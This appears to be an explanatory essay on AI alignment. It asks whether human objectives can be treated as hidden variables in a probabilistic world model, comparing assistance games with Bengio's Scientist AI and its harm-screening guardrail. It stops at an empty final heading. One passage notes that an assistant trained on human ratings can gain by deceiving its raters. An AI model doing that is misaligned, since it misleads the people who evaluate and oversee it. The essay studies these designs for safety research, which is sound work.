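# Are human objectives just another hidden variable in a probabilistic world model?

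## Two designs that reason under uncertainty, and the question between them

Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence are based on the idea that a machine should keep track of what it does not know, but they differ in what the machine is uncertain about. In an assistance game, a machine works for a person without at first knowing what that person wants, and learns this as it works. The Scientist AI, a design by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, weighs rival theories of how the world works, assigns probabilities to statements, and has no goals of its own.

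But people are part of the world, and a theory that left out what they want would predict their behaviour badly, so a system that models the world thoroughly will also model human objectives. (A human objective here is whatever a person or group wants or values and a system should serve; whether that is one definite thing is disputed.) Perhaps uncertainty about human objectives is ordinary uncertainty about one more feature of the world, and the two designs differ only in how they use what they learn about those objectives. We call this thesis the reduction.

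### Probabilities for things nobody observes

Someone finds the lawn wet in the morning. It may have rained overnight, the sprinkler may have run, or there may only be dew. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass as an example of reasoning from an effect to its cause. The numbers below are invented.

Bayesian updating starts with a prior probability for each explanation, set before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the products to add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior probabilities. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D, P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H).

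| Overnight | Prior | Chance of wet grass | Chance of dry pavement | Posterior after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain fell | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Neither (dew) | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

Wet grass alone puts rain in front, at 0.54 against 0.36 for the sprinkler. A dry pavement outside the fence then turns the order round. (The table treats the two observations as independent once the cause is given.)

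What happened overnight is a hidden, or latent, variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain its data but that nobody observes directly. A world model explains observations by theories of how the world works, and the table contains a very small world model. It also makes predictions. Suppose the lawn across the road has a 0.9 chance of being wet if rain fell and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Averaging over the three explanations, each weighted by its posterior, gives a chance of about 0.19 that the lawn is wet.

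The model can also include whether the householder wants a green lawn. Suppose there is an even chance that she does, and that people who want one run the sprinkler on 35% of nights, while those who don't run it on 5%. The sprinkler's overall chance of running is still 0.20, as in the table. By the same arithmetic as before, the wet grass and dry pavement raise the probability that she wants a green lawn from 0.50 to 0.73, without anyone having asked her.

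The result depends on the 35 and the 5. Together those figures amount to a planner, which is the assumed rule by which a person turns an objective into behaviour, mistakes included. We might swap the two figures for a clumsy householder who wants the lawn dry but keeps setting the timer wrongly, and the same evidence would then lower the probability to 0.27.

### The assistance game

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot easily interfere with should be sure of the purpose they put into it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with that warning and King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looked like a remedy. An algorithm observes a person's behaviour, assumes the behaviour is close to optimal, and works out the reward function (the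 rule that scores outcomes) that would explain it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with this as a way to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from watching people in the morning would want coffee for itself instead of wanting them to have it. The second fault is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, as though nobody were watching, teaches the robot poorly because she never shows it where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

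Their answer was to treat the whole thing as a game with two players on the same side, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; "assistance game" is now the common name. It consists of:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the present state and both players' actions;
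- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, stays the same throughout, and is visible only to the human;
- a single reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which pays both players the same amount;
- a common prior, meaning a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

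At the start of the game, the initial state and the parameter θ are drawn from the prior. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The robot never sees θ, so it has to infer it from the human's actions. Because the game can be turned into a single-agent planning problem, the robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ to choose well.

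In the paper's small example, a human and a robot share a reward for making office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.51, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. Suppose the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that she acts as if alone. After seeing two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above one half, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, worth 0.02 less to her, the robot would have inferred that she has little preference and made 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, she does better by teaching the robot her preferences, even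 though the game doesn't reward teaching itself.

So how much an action reveals about what the human wants depends on what she would have done had she wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent restatement of the model, treats this as the distinctive feature of assistance games. The robot's change of belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it sees. Some earlier work had modelled the human as part of the robot's environment, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player to capture the incentive to teach. That choice is awkward for the reduction, since a world model would seem to put people back into the environment.

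Later versions loosen some of the assumptions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preference may differ from one round to the next, though nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues for assistance games over the more common practice of training assistants on human feedback. An assistant scored by people's ratings can gain by deceiving the raters, whereas an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by misleading the human, because its score depends on the true hidden reward.

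### The Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal came from a different worry, about machines having any goals at all. In *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post, he modeled it on an idealized theoretical scientist who reads everything, runs no experiments, and only proposes explanations. The 2025 paper develops this into a research plan and identifies three ingredients of dangerous agency: the means to affect the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. The Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can affect the world only by giving probabilities.

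The system has two components. A world model generates causal theories to explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits and how briefly it can be stated. Each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories, as in the prediction about the lawn across the road. For any realistic world there are far too many theories to sum over exactly, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the sum. They argue that averaging makes the system more cautious. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that relies on a single theory may pick the one that doesn't, but a system that averages will still report a substantial risk.

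Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later presented a formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their model is built from statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each with a true-or-false variable. A predictor, Q(y | x), returns a probability for a statement y given a context x. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data. The predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that training never rewards it for the effects its answers have once someone uses them.

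Most of the data are things people have said, and the design records them as statements. If a Flat Earth Society web page contains the claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the observation is that the page contains this claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate hidden variable, and the rest of the data give the claim a negligible probability. Agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs are also hidden, and Bengio and colleagues say that one can generally do no better than infer their probability.

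The predictor only produces numbers. Surrounding code controls what to release, using a guardrail that blocks an answer or an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. The 2026 paper applies the guardrail to every query, and its safety theorem covers only a predictor guarded in this way. The guardrail compares the predicted probability of a specified harmful event if the system releases the answer with the probability if it gives no answer. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not) by a set threshold or more, the system withholds it. For example, going from one chance in a thousand to two in a thousand raises the log-odds by about 0.69. The same guardrail can screen actions proposed by another AI system that does have goals.

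*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, to show how far an AI system meets the specification according to the world model. Both Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 assistance-game paper, contributed to the 2024 paper.

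### The reduction and its three claims

Researchers usually distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about the task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) gives the standard account, in which ordinary models of planning under partial information cover the first kind and treat the reward function as known, while assistance games add the second. On this account, not knowing whether the shop has flour and not knowing what sort of cake the user wants are separate problems for a shopping agent.

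Bengio's own writings blur the distinction between the two designs, because they already treat human preferences as hidden variables in the world model. *AI Scientists* mentions Russell's idea that a machine should estimate its uncertainty about human preferences, and suggests that a Bayesian world model could include harm as any particular person interprets it. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post from February 2024, advises against having people label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit the labels. It proposes that the system consider every plausible interpretation of harm in light of the whole of human culture, perhaps after people have said in plain language which harms they care about. In the 2026 paper, "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is a valid statement and so gets its own variable, while "Red is the best color"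 is not valid.

The reduction combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first, the representation claim, is that a modeller can write human objectives as variables in the world model, as the lawn example did with the householder's wish for green grass. The second, the inference claim, is that ordinary evidence and ordinary updating are enough to learn those variables, so steps like the one from 0.50 to 0.73 need no other input. The third, the design claim, is that if the first two hold, the assistance game and the Scientist AI differ only in whether the system acts on its posterior. Both would arrive at 0.73, but the Scientist AI would report the number, while the assistance-game robot would use it to decide whether to turn on the sprinkler.

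A model could contain a variable for what the householder wants, yet watching her might never settle its value if every record of her behaviour fits both one objective pursued well and a different one pursued badly. Or an onlooker could learn the value perfectly, but a robot's actions might still change matters, because she behaves differently once a robot is looking after the garden.

There are three views on whether human objectives are just another hidden variable. The first is that they are variables like any other, and a good enough world model will learn them along with everything else. The second is that objectives can be written down as variables but data alone cannot determine them, because distinguishing what a person wants from what she does by mistake requires a normative assumption that successful prediction does not test. The third is that a person may have no settled objective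 to represent. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether the person has one at all.

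## The case that objectives are hidden variables like any other

The first of the three views starts from prediction. Much of the data a general world model has to explain is what people did, said or wrote, and what they wanted is a large part of why they did it. A model that doesn't represent people's goals could still learn regularities, such as a man walking to the station at eight every morning, but it would have little basis for predicting what he would do on the day the station closes. A model that includes his wish to get to work can predict that he will look for a bus, even if he has never taken one.

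So training for accurate prediction should by itself favour models that represent goals, whether or not anyone plans to serve those goals. This simplest form of the representation claim needs no special theory of value.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

Cognitive scientists built a detailed version of this idea some years before the first paper on assistance games. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off on the next one. Onlookers make such guesses without effort, and Baker and colleagues propose that they do it by inverting a model of planning to infer goals from actions.

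The forward model takes a goal and some surroundings and gives the probability of each action. It is a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choice that lists the states of the world, the actions available, what each action leads to and what it costs. Here every move costs something until the agent reaches its goal, so a sensible agent takes the shortest route. Real agents are not always sensible, so a parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With a high β it almost always does, and with a low β it wanders. This is a planner in the sense of the lawn example, and Bayes' rule turns it round:

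P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The formula is the same as in the wet grass example, with a goal in place of rain. Prediction also works the same way, by averaging over the possible goals. Some earlier models of goal recognition needed either a ready-made account of what people do for each goal or a large dataset from which to estimate one. Baker and colleagues instead rely on the general principle that people act more or less efficiently to get what they want, so they can predict behavior in situations that nobody has observed yet.

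To find out whether people reason this way, researchers showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Participants were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a short cut to B, so an alien heading for B would have gone through it. At one point on a path around the wall, the alien's latest steps fitted A and B equally well, yet participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

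The model that matched these ratings best allowed the goal to change along the way. Its correlation with the participants' average ratings was 0.97, against 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal. A crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96, so the overall figures hardly separate it from the best model. The trials with the gap do separate them, because the crude rule gave A and B about equal ratings there. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a whole path and judged the alien's goal at an earlier point on it. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model, 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

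Bayesian updating doesn't require a fixed θ, so the first view is compatible with the finding that the changing-goal model fitted best, even though θ stays fixed in an assistance game. The goal can be treated as a variable whose value changes over time, like the temperature, and the changing-goal model includes a probability that the goal switches after each step.

The experiments show that people treat goals as hidden causes of behaviour, and that a fairly simple Bayesian model reproduces their judgements. They can't show that such judgements are right about anyone's real goals, because the aliens had no goals beyond the routes the experimenters drew, and the participants chose from a list of three. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, a later article that adapts inverse planning to predict emotions, cites earlier studies in which such models closely matched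 how observers infer other people's beliefs, preferences, costs and habits, but a match with observers' inferences doesn't show that those inferences are correct.

Baker and colleagues also describe the inference as ill-posed, because many mental states could produce the same behaviour and only strong prior knowledge about goals narrows them down. For instance, the fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, while the other models could explain it by a new goal or an errand. The rival view in the next section starts from such alternatives. A defender of the first view can cite Baker and colleagues' comparison with vision. Recovering a scene from an image is ill-posed in the same way and also takes strong prior knowledge, but nobody concludes that the tables and chairs in the scene are not ordinary parts of the world.

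*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, applies the idea to machines. Its designers would train a world model purely for predictive accuracy. One program would then locate a particular person, the operator, in the model and estimate how they behave across situations, including hypothetical ones. A second program would use this estimate to produce a probability distribution over the operator's utility function (a rule that scores how good each outcome is). The designers would add a module that chooses actions only once that distribution was good enough.

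The second program weighs a utility function's simplicity against how well the operator does by it. As with theories in the Scientist AI, each extra bit of description halves the function's prior. The likelihood is higher when fewer randomly chosen policies (ways of behaving) would do at least as well as the operator. In the simplest version, the likelihood is one divided by the fraction of policies that would. Suppose one function needs 10 bits, and one random policy in 1,000 would do at least as well by it as the operator does. A second needs 13 bits, so its prior is 8 times smaller, but only one random policy in 100,000 would match the operator, so its likelihood is 100 times greater. The second function is then 12.5 times as probable.

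Under this scheme, an occasional blunder usually lowers the estimate of the operator's capability, because adding a strange exception to the utility function would incur a larger penalty. The proposal has acknowledged gaps. Nobody knows, even in principle, how to pick out every computation inside a neural network's world model, and a search for capable agents with simple goals might find chess programs or thermometers before the operator. These gaps make the representation claim harder to use, but they don't refute it, since a model can contain a variable for what someone wants even if nobody can find it.

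### One hidden state for the facts and the objective

The mathematics of assistance games largely supports treating goals as part of the world model. The standard engineering tool for acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which extends the process described above to an agent that can't see the state directly. The agent receives observations, keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, and picks actions based on their expected reward.

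Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate the connection with a cooking example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot cook with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one ingredient or nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal she wanted.

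Suppose first that she chooses her ingredients by looking only at what she wants and what is already prepared. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP. The state is a pair (x, θ), where x is the food prepared so far and θ is the recipe she has in mind. Her actions are the robot's observations, and she is part of the environment. When the robot takes action a_R, the probability that she takes action a_H and the state becomes (x′, θ′) is a product of three factors:

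P(x′, θ′, a_H | x, θ, a_R) = P(a_H | x, θ, a_R) × T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) × [θ′ = θ]

The first factor is the planner, which gives her action for each recipe she might want. The second is the physics of the kitchen. The third equals 1 if the recipe stays the same and 0 if it doesn't. It is the only factor that treats θ as special, but many facts that have nothing to do with human objectives also stay the same while dinner is cooking, such as whether the oven runs on gas.

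Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that many existing algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning amount to estimating a state that includes the unobserved reward parameter. They show that an earlier model of assistance, which put a hidden goal into the state, is a special case of their game.

The full game is harder because the human, like the paperclip maker in section 1, may choose her actions to teach the robot. The first factor in the product then depends on the robot's plans, so she can't be modeled as a fixed part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and tells the robot which action to take. The coordinator also gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". They prove that the coordinator faces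 a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ, and that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

The drawback is the very large number of possible instructions. With four actions for each player and two recipes, the human has 4² = 16 possible rules for choosing an action given the recipe, and the robot has 4 actions, which makes 64 combinations at each step. With ten recipes there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues greatly reduce this search. Because the human already knows θ, their algorithm can work out how she would respond to any plan the robot might follow, so it has to search only over the robot's 4 actions. Their version also allows for a human who doesn't always act optimally, as long as there is a formula for how her choices depend on the value of her options.

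These results support the representation claim and the inference claim by showing that the state can include θ alongside the facts and that Bayes' rule can update beliefs about both. This support is limited because the results assume that the designer knows the human's planner or can dictate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both parties to follow a coordinated policy is clearly infeasible in reality.

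In the assistance game, both players can see the world state x, so the robot only has to infer the human's objective θ. POMDPs don't require x to be visible, so a fact and an objective can both be hidden. For example, a robot tidying a study may throw out some papers, but it doesn't know whether the owner wants them or whether they are the only copies. It gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and treats the two as independent. The owner then files a similar paper. The probability that she does this is 0.8 if she wants the papers and 0.2 if she doesn't, whether or not other copies exist.

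| Does the owner want the papers? | Is this the only copy? | Before | After she files a similar paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The probability that she wants the papers has gone from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that this is the only copy is still 0.5, and the probability that throwing the papers out would destroy a wanted only copy is 0.4. If the robot had found a second copy in a drawer, the same arithmetic would have changed the other variable. (What the robot should do about the 0.4 is a matter for its decision rule.)

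A person's behaviour can be evidence about both the world and their wishes. Suppose that, instead of filing a similar paper, the owner puts these papers in a fireproof box. Assume she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wants them and has no other copy, and 0.1 in each of the other three cases. Starting again from the "Before" column, the probability that she wants them rises to 0.82, and so does the probability that this is the only copy. The probability that both are true is 0.73. A robot with separate accounts of facts and wishes would multiply 0.82 by 0.82, get 0.67, and underestimate the danger. This is a practical argument for the first view, because only a joint distribution represents the connection between facts and wishes.

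### An uncertain utility function as a fixed one

Someone might still object that θ is a different kind of thing from a spare copy in a drawer. The copy's existence is a fact the robot takes into account, whereas θ determines what the robot is trying to achieve, and being unsure what to aim for doesn't feel like being unsure about a fact.

In *Moral uncertainty*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a way to rewrite uncertainty about objectives as uncertainty about the world. If an agent has several candidate utility functions, and some fact about the world determines which is correct, the agent can use one overall function that takes both the outcome and that fact as inputs. If w is the way the world is and i(w) is the candidate that w makes correct, the overall function is V(outcome, w) = U_i(w)(outcome). The agent is then certain about V and uncertain only about w.

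In his deliberately silly example, eating cake is worth 8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he didn't. The agent therefore has a reason to study history, though it will never be quite certain whether Oswald did it.

The strength of the agent's reason to find out whether Oswald was guilty depends on its alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gives his guilt a probability of 0.7, and that cake is worth 8 if he was guilty and 10 if he wasn't. Pie is worth 8.8 either way. Cake is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6 on average, so the agent would choose pie. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose pie if Oswald was guilty and cake if he wasn't, for an average of 9.16. Learning the truth is therefore worth 0.36 to the agent. A geologist would use the same calculation to decide whether to pay for a test drilling.

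Some facts are out of reach, though. Yudkowsky imagines that the correct utility function depends on a fair quantum coin, flipped inside a sealed box that explosives then destroy. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out how the coin landed will act as though it had a single utility function all along, the average of the two. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the general formula. After the agent has learned everything it can, it behaves as if it were maximizing

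U = P(1) × U₁ + P(2) × U₂ + …

where P(1), P(2) and so on are the probabilities that remain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a corresponding result for assistance games in which the human teaches first and the robot then works alone. In the second phase, the robot gets no more evidence about θ, and its best policy is to maximize reward for its average θ. The robot in the paperclip example followed this rule when it acted on its average of 0.75.

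Averaging over possible objectives is consistent with the reduction, since an agent would treat any other undiscoverable fact the same way. But it does limit the inference claim, because uncertainty about an objective gives a machine a reason to watch, ask or wait only if some observation could provide evidence about that objective. Otherwise the machine in practice has a fixed objective, which may be the wrong one.

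The rewriting is also easy, because it works for any list of utility functions and any fact that someone chooses to tie them to. An example about cake and Kennedy is therefore as good as any other. (The 8 and the 10 must also be on a common scale, which is a separate difficulty.) For human objectives, someone has to supply the link between the facts and the utility functions. Arbital describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. A superintelligent system would be good at working out the physical facts, so having such a function would probably solve the whole problem.

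A rule for finding out what people value could plausibly be much shorter than a full statement of everything they value, just as "whatever is on her shopping list" is shorter than most shopping lists. This gives the first view some support. But according to Arbital, as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule of this kind that survived immediate criticism. The claim that objectives can be represented as a hidden variable is therefore secure, but it is much less clear that this tells us how to specify them in practice.

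### Intentions in the Scientist AI

Bengio's writings rely on much of this reduction without explicitly arguing for it. In his 2023 post *AI Scientists*, the system generates theories that can explain people's actions by combining their intentions with how the world works. A theory generally has to fill in the hidden explanations for each observation in the data, and an intention is one such explanation. The same world model could also include a particular society's social norms and laws, as well as one person's idea of harm.

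The post also contains an early form of the design claim. Bengio describes a second neural network that learns only from the theory-generating one and answers questions. People could use it as an oracle, or they could include a goal and some sensor readings in the question and have it direct actions. The network would have the same knowledge of what people want in both cases, but it would be asked to use that knowledge differently.

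In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues come closest to saying outright that uncertainty about human objectives and uncertainty about the world are the same thing. They do so while discussing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when someone makes it a target. Their example is an apocryphal nail factory that had to meet a quota for the number of nails and made masses of tiny, useless ones. A powerful AI system could do the same with any imperfect statement of what people want. They propose that the system stay suitably uncertain about how the world works, "including human intentions", and act only conservatively given that uncertainty. They add that the general approach is not new, and cite the 2016 assistance-game paper.

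The remark is made in passing and without proof, but it includes human intentions among the things a world model is uncertain about and treats assistance games as an earlier instance of the same approach. The paper also maintains that a system can model agents scientifically without being an agent. If so, the Scientist AI could learn what people want without wanting anything itself, which matters for the design claim.

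By 2026 the group had a formal language for this, which replaces "Red is the best color" with "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". In their discussion of contested claims, Bengio and colleagues also convert the sentence into a record that Yoshua Bengio said it. The system can observe this record, and the preference is a hidden variable that would help explain it, as well as, say, a red bicycle and a wardrobe of red jumpers.

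The design depends on explanations of this kind prevailing over mere imitation of what people say. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one hidden fact can explain many scattered remarks, which makes for a more compact theory. They present this as an assumption to test experimentally.

From all this, the system learns about people's preferences, but not whether red really is the best colour. The paper treats ethics the same way. Everyone can agree that a certain person said torture is wrong, whatever they think about the status of moral claims, and the system can learn from that record without settling the question. If moral claims do have definite truth values, the paper doesn't guarantee that the system will converge on them. This matters less for the reduction than it might seem, because a machine can paint Yoshua's fence the colour he likes without knowing whether that colour is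 the best.

The 2026 paper supports the inference claim less strongly than the representation claim. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computing power their predictor would match the Bayesian posterior on statements that observation could in principle settle. For statements that observation can't settle, such as those about intentions, they argue that the predictor would correctly judge whether the posterior probability lies within a given range. In both cases the target is the probability that the data support, and more computing power doesn't make the data more informative. If everything Yoshua has ever said and done leaves the probability that he prefers red at 0.6, a perfect predictor would output 0.6.

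## The view that data cannot fix the objective without a normative assumption

On the second view of human objectives, no amount of data would answer some questions about what people want. An observer could know what a person would do in every possible situation and still not know what she wants, because the same behaviour fits many objectives, each paired with a different account of how well she pursues it. Choosing among them requires a normative assumption about what counts as her real objective or as a mistake. By contrast, if everything Yoshua has said and done so far leaves the probability that he prefers red at 0.6, more data might still change that probability.

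Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the fullest argument for this view. They start by making the data perfect. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every state, so it would learn nothing by watching her any longer. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of her policy π if p(R) = π. (A model of human rationality that is slightly wrong can also mislead an observer in practice, for instance by treating a repeated mistake as a wish, but the question here is what perfect data could settle.)

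### One behaviour, several objectives

Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee at breakfast and always takes tea.

| How she plans | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whichever scores higher | +1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Takes whichever scores lower | −1 | +1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

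Every row predicts tea with certainty, so each new breakfast has a likelihood of 1 in every row, and Bayes' rule does not change the rows' relative probabilities. An observer who starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 will have the same probabilities after a thousand breakfasts.

The reversed planner also explains evidence from elsewhere, such as her buying tea, ordering it in cafés and complaining when it runs out. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) make the same predictions about everything she might ever do.

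The general result is a "no free lunch" theorem, a name for proofs that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because the planner in the table's last row returns the same policy for any reward function at all. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given an objective is

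P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Mindermann and Armstrong regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Hedging doesn't solve the helper's problem either. Its regret is the difference between the most value it could have achieved and the value it did achieve. Whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function, a result that Mindermann and Armstrong take from earlier work on corrupted rewards. The helper's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes under R, so one of them must be at least half of that gap. In the breakfast example, the gap is 2, and a helper that tosses a coin between tea and coffee has an expected regret of 1 whether she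 loves tea or hates it.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Ordinary science faces a similar difficulty, since countless odd theories fit any set of data. Scientists usually respond by favouring simple theories, as the Scientist AI's prior does. One might therefore expect this preference to rule out the hypothesis that a woman always seeks out what she hates, because it is needlessly complicated.

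Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take any pair that fits the woman's behaviour, including the one her friends would give. Running its planner on its reward function yields her policy, and a little more code turns the policy into any of these:

- a planner that always returns her policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
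- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else;
- the greedy pair with both signs reversed, so that she always does what she likes least.

They call these pairs degenerate. The construction also works from the shortest pair, so each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the minimum. A machine that adopted the greedy pair would conclude that she wanted to miss every train she missed.

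Simplicity also fails to separate the sensible pair from its negation, (−p, −R). Negating both parts takes only a short instruction, and may add no length at all, because the program can replace "take the highest score" with "take the lowest" and swap the pluses and minuses in the scoring. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that writes the sensible pair as a single 0 and needs millions of symbols for everything else, but they would already have to know the sensible pair.

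*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows in its appendices that the same problem remains under some other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the zero-reward pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but should allow others that split the complexity between the two parts in whatever proportion the rule requires.

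Simplicity may also actively favour the wrong pairs, but this is less certain. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length. A sensible planner has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one study of anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so any one verdict adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

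But a sensible pair can be very complicated and still be no more complicated than human behaviour requires. If brains produce that behaviour by something like planning towards objectives, the shortest program for it might contain the sensible pair. The zero-reward pair would then be slightly longer, because it would consist of that program plus a wrapper. This objection seems right, but it gives the sensible pair little advantage. A three-bit wrapper would favour it by only eight to one, and the mirror image needs no wrapper.

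### The contrast with physics

Armstrong explains what is unusual about this in a short post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation will favour one theory over the other. Occam's razor favours Einstein's, but the choice makes no practical difference, because an engineer who used the angel theory to correct satellite clocks would still get the right time.

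Two objectives that predict the same behaviour are just as interchangeable for someone who only wants predictions. A café owner deciding how much tea to order can use any row of the breakfast table. But the person pouring the drink has to choose between rows, because one implies pouring tea and another implies pouring coffee.

A comment on Armstrong's post notes that the two theories of gravity are not interchangeable for someone who cares about angels, because that person might behave differently in a world that has them. Even in physics, then, undetectable differences matter whenever the value of an outcome depends on them, as it nearly always does with human objectives.

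Physics has other choices that data leave open. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty, or put it all into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Bengio and colleagues mention that their formalism can't distinguish a model in which mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds from one in which mass in pounds causes mass in kilograms. So objectives are not unusual in having several accounts that fit the data. In physics, though, rival accounts usually either predict different results for some experiment, which someone can then run, or make no difference to what anyone should do. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already has the result of every possible experiment on the woman's behaviour, but what to give her for breakfast still depends on which account the observer chooses.

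This undermines the reduction's inference claim. The representation claim still holds, because a modeller can define a probability distribution over pairs of p and R. But ordinary evidence and updating are not enough to learn R, because pairs that fit the evidence equally well keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior. The design claim therefore lacks one of its premises, although both designs have the same gap to fill. An assistance game fills it by assuming a planner for the human, while the Scientist AI has to fill it from its prior or from what it learns about language.

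Without a good normative assumption, a machine that acts must average over the candidate objectives, like the agent whose quantum coin is out of reach. The average depends on how the objectives are weighted, and observing more breakfasts would never show which weights were better. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the rows of the table, serving tea is worth 0.85 on average. With weights of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, it is worth −0.10, and the machine serves coffee.

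### What behaviour can settle once there is a planner

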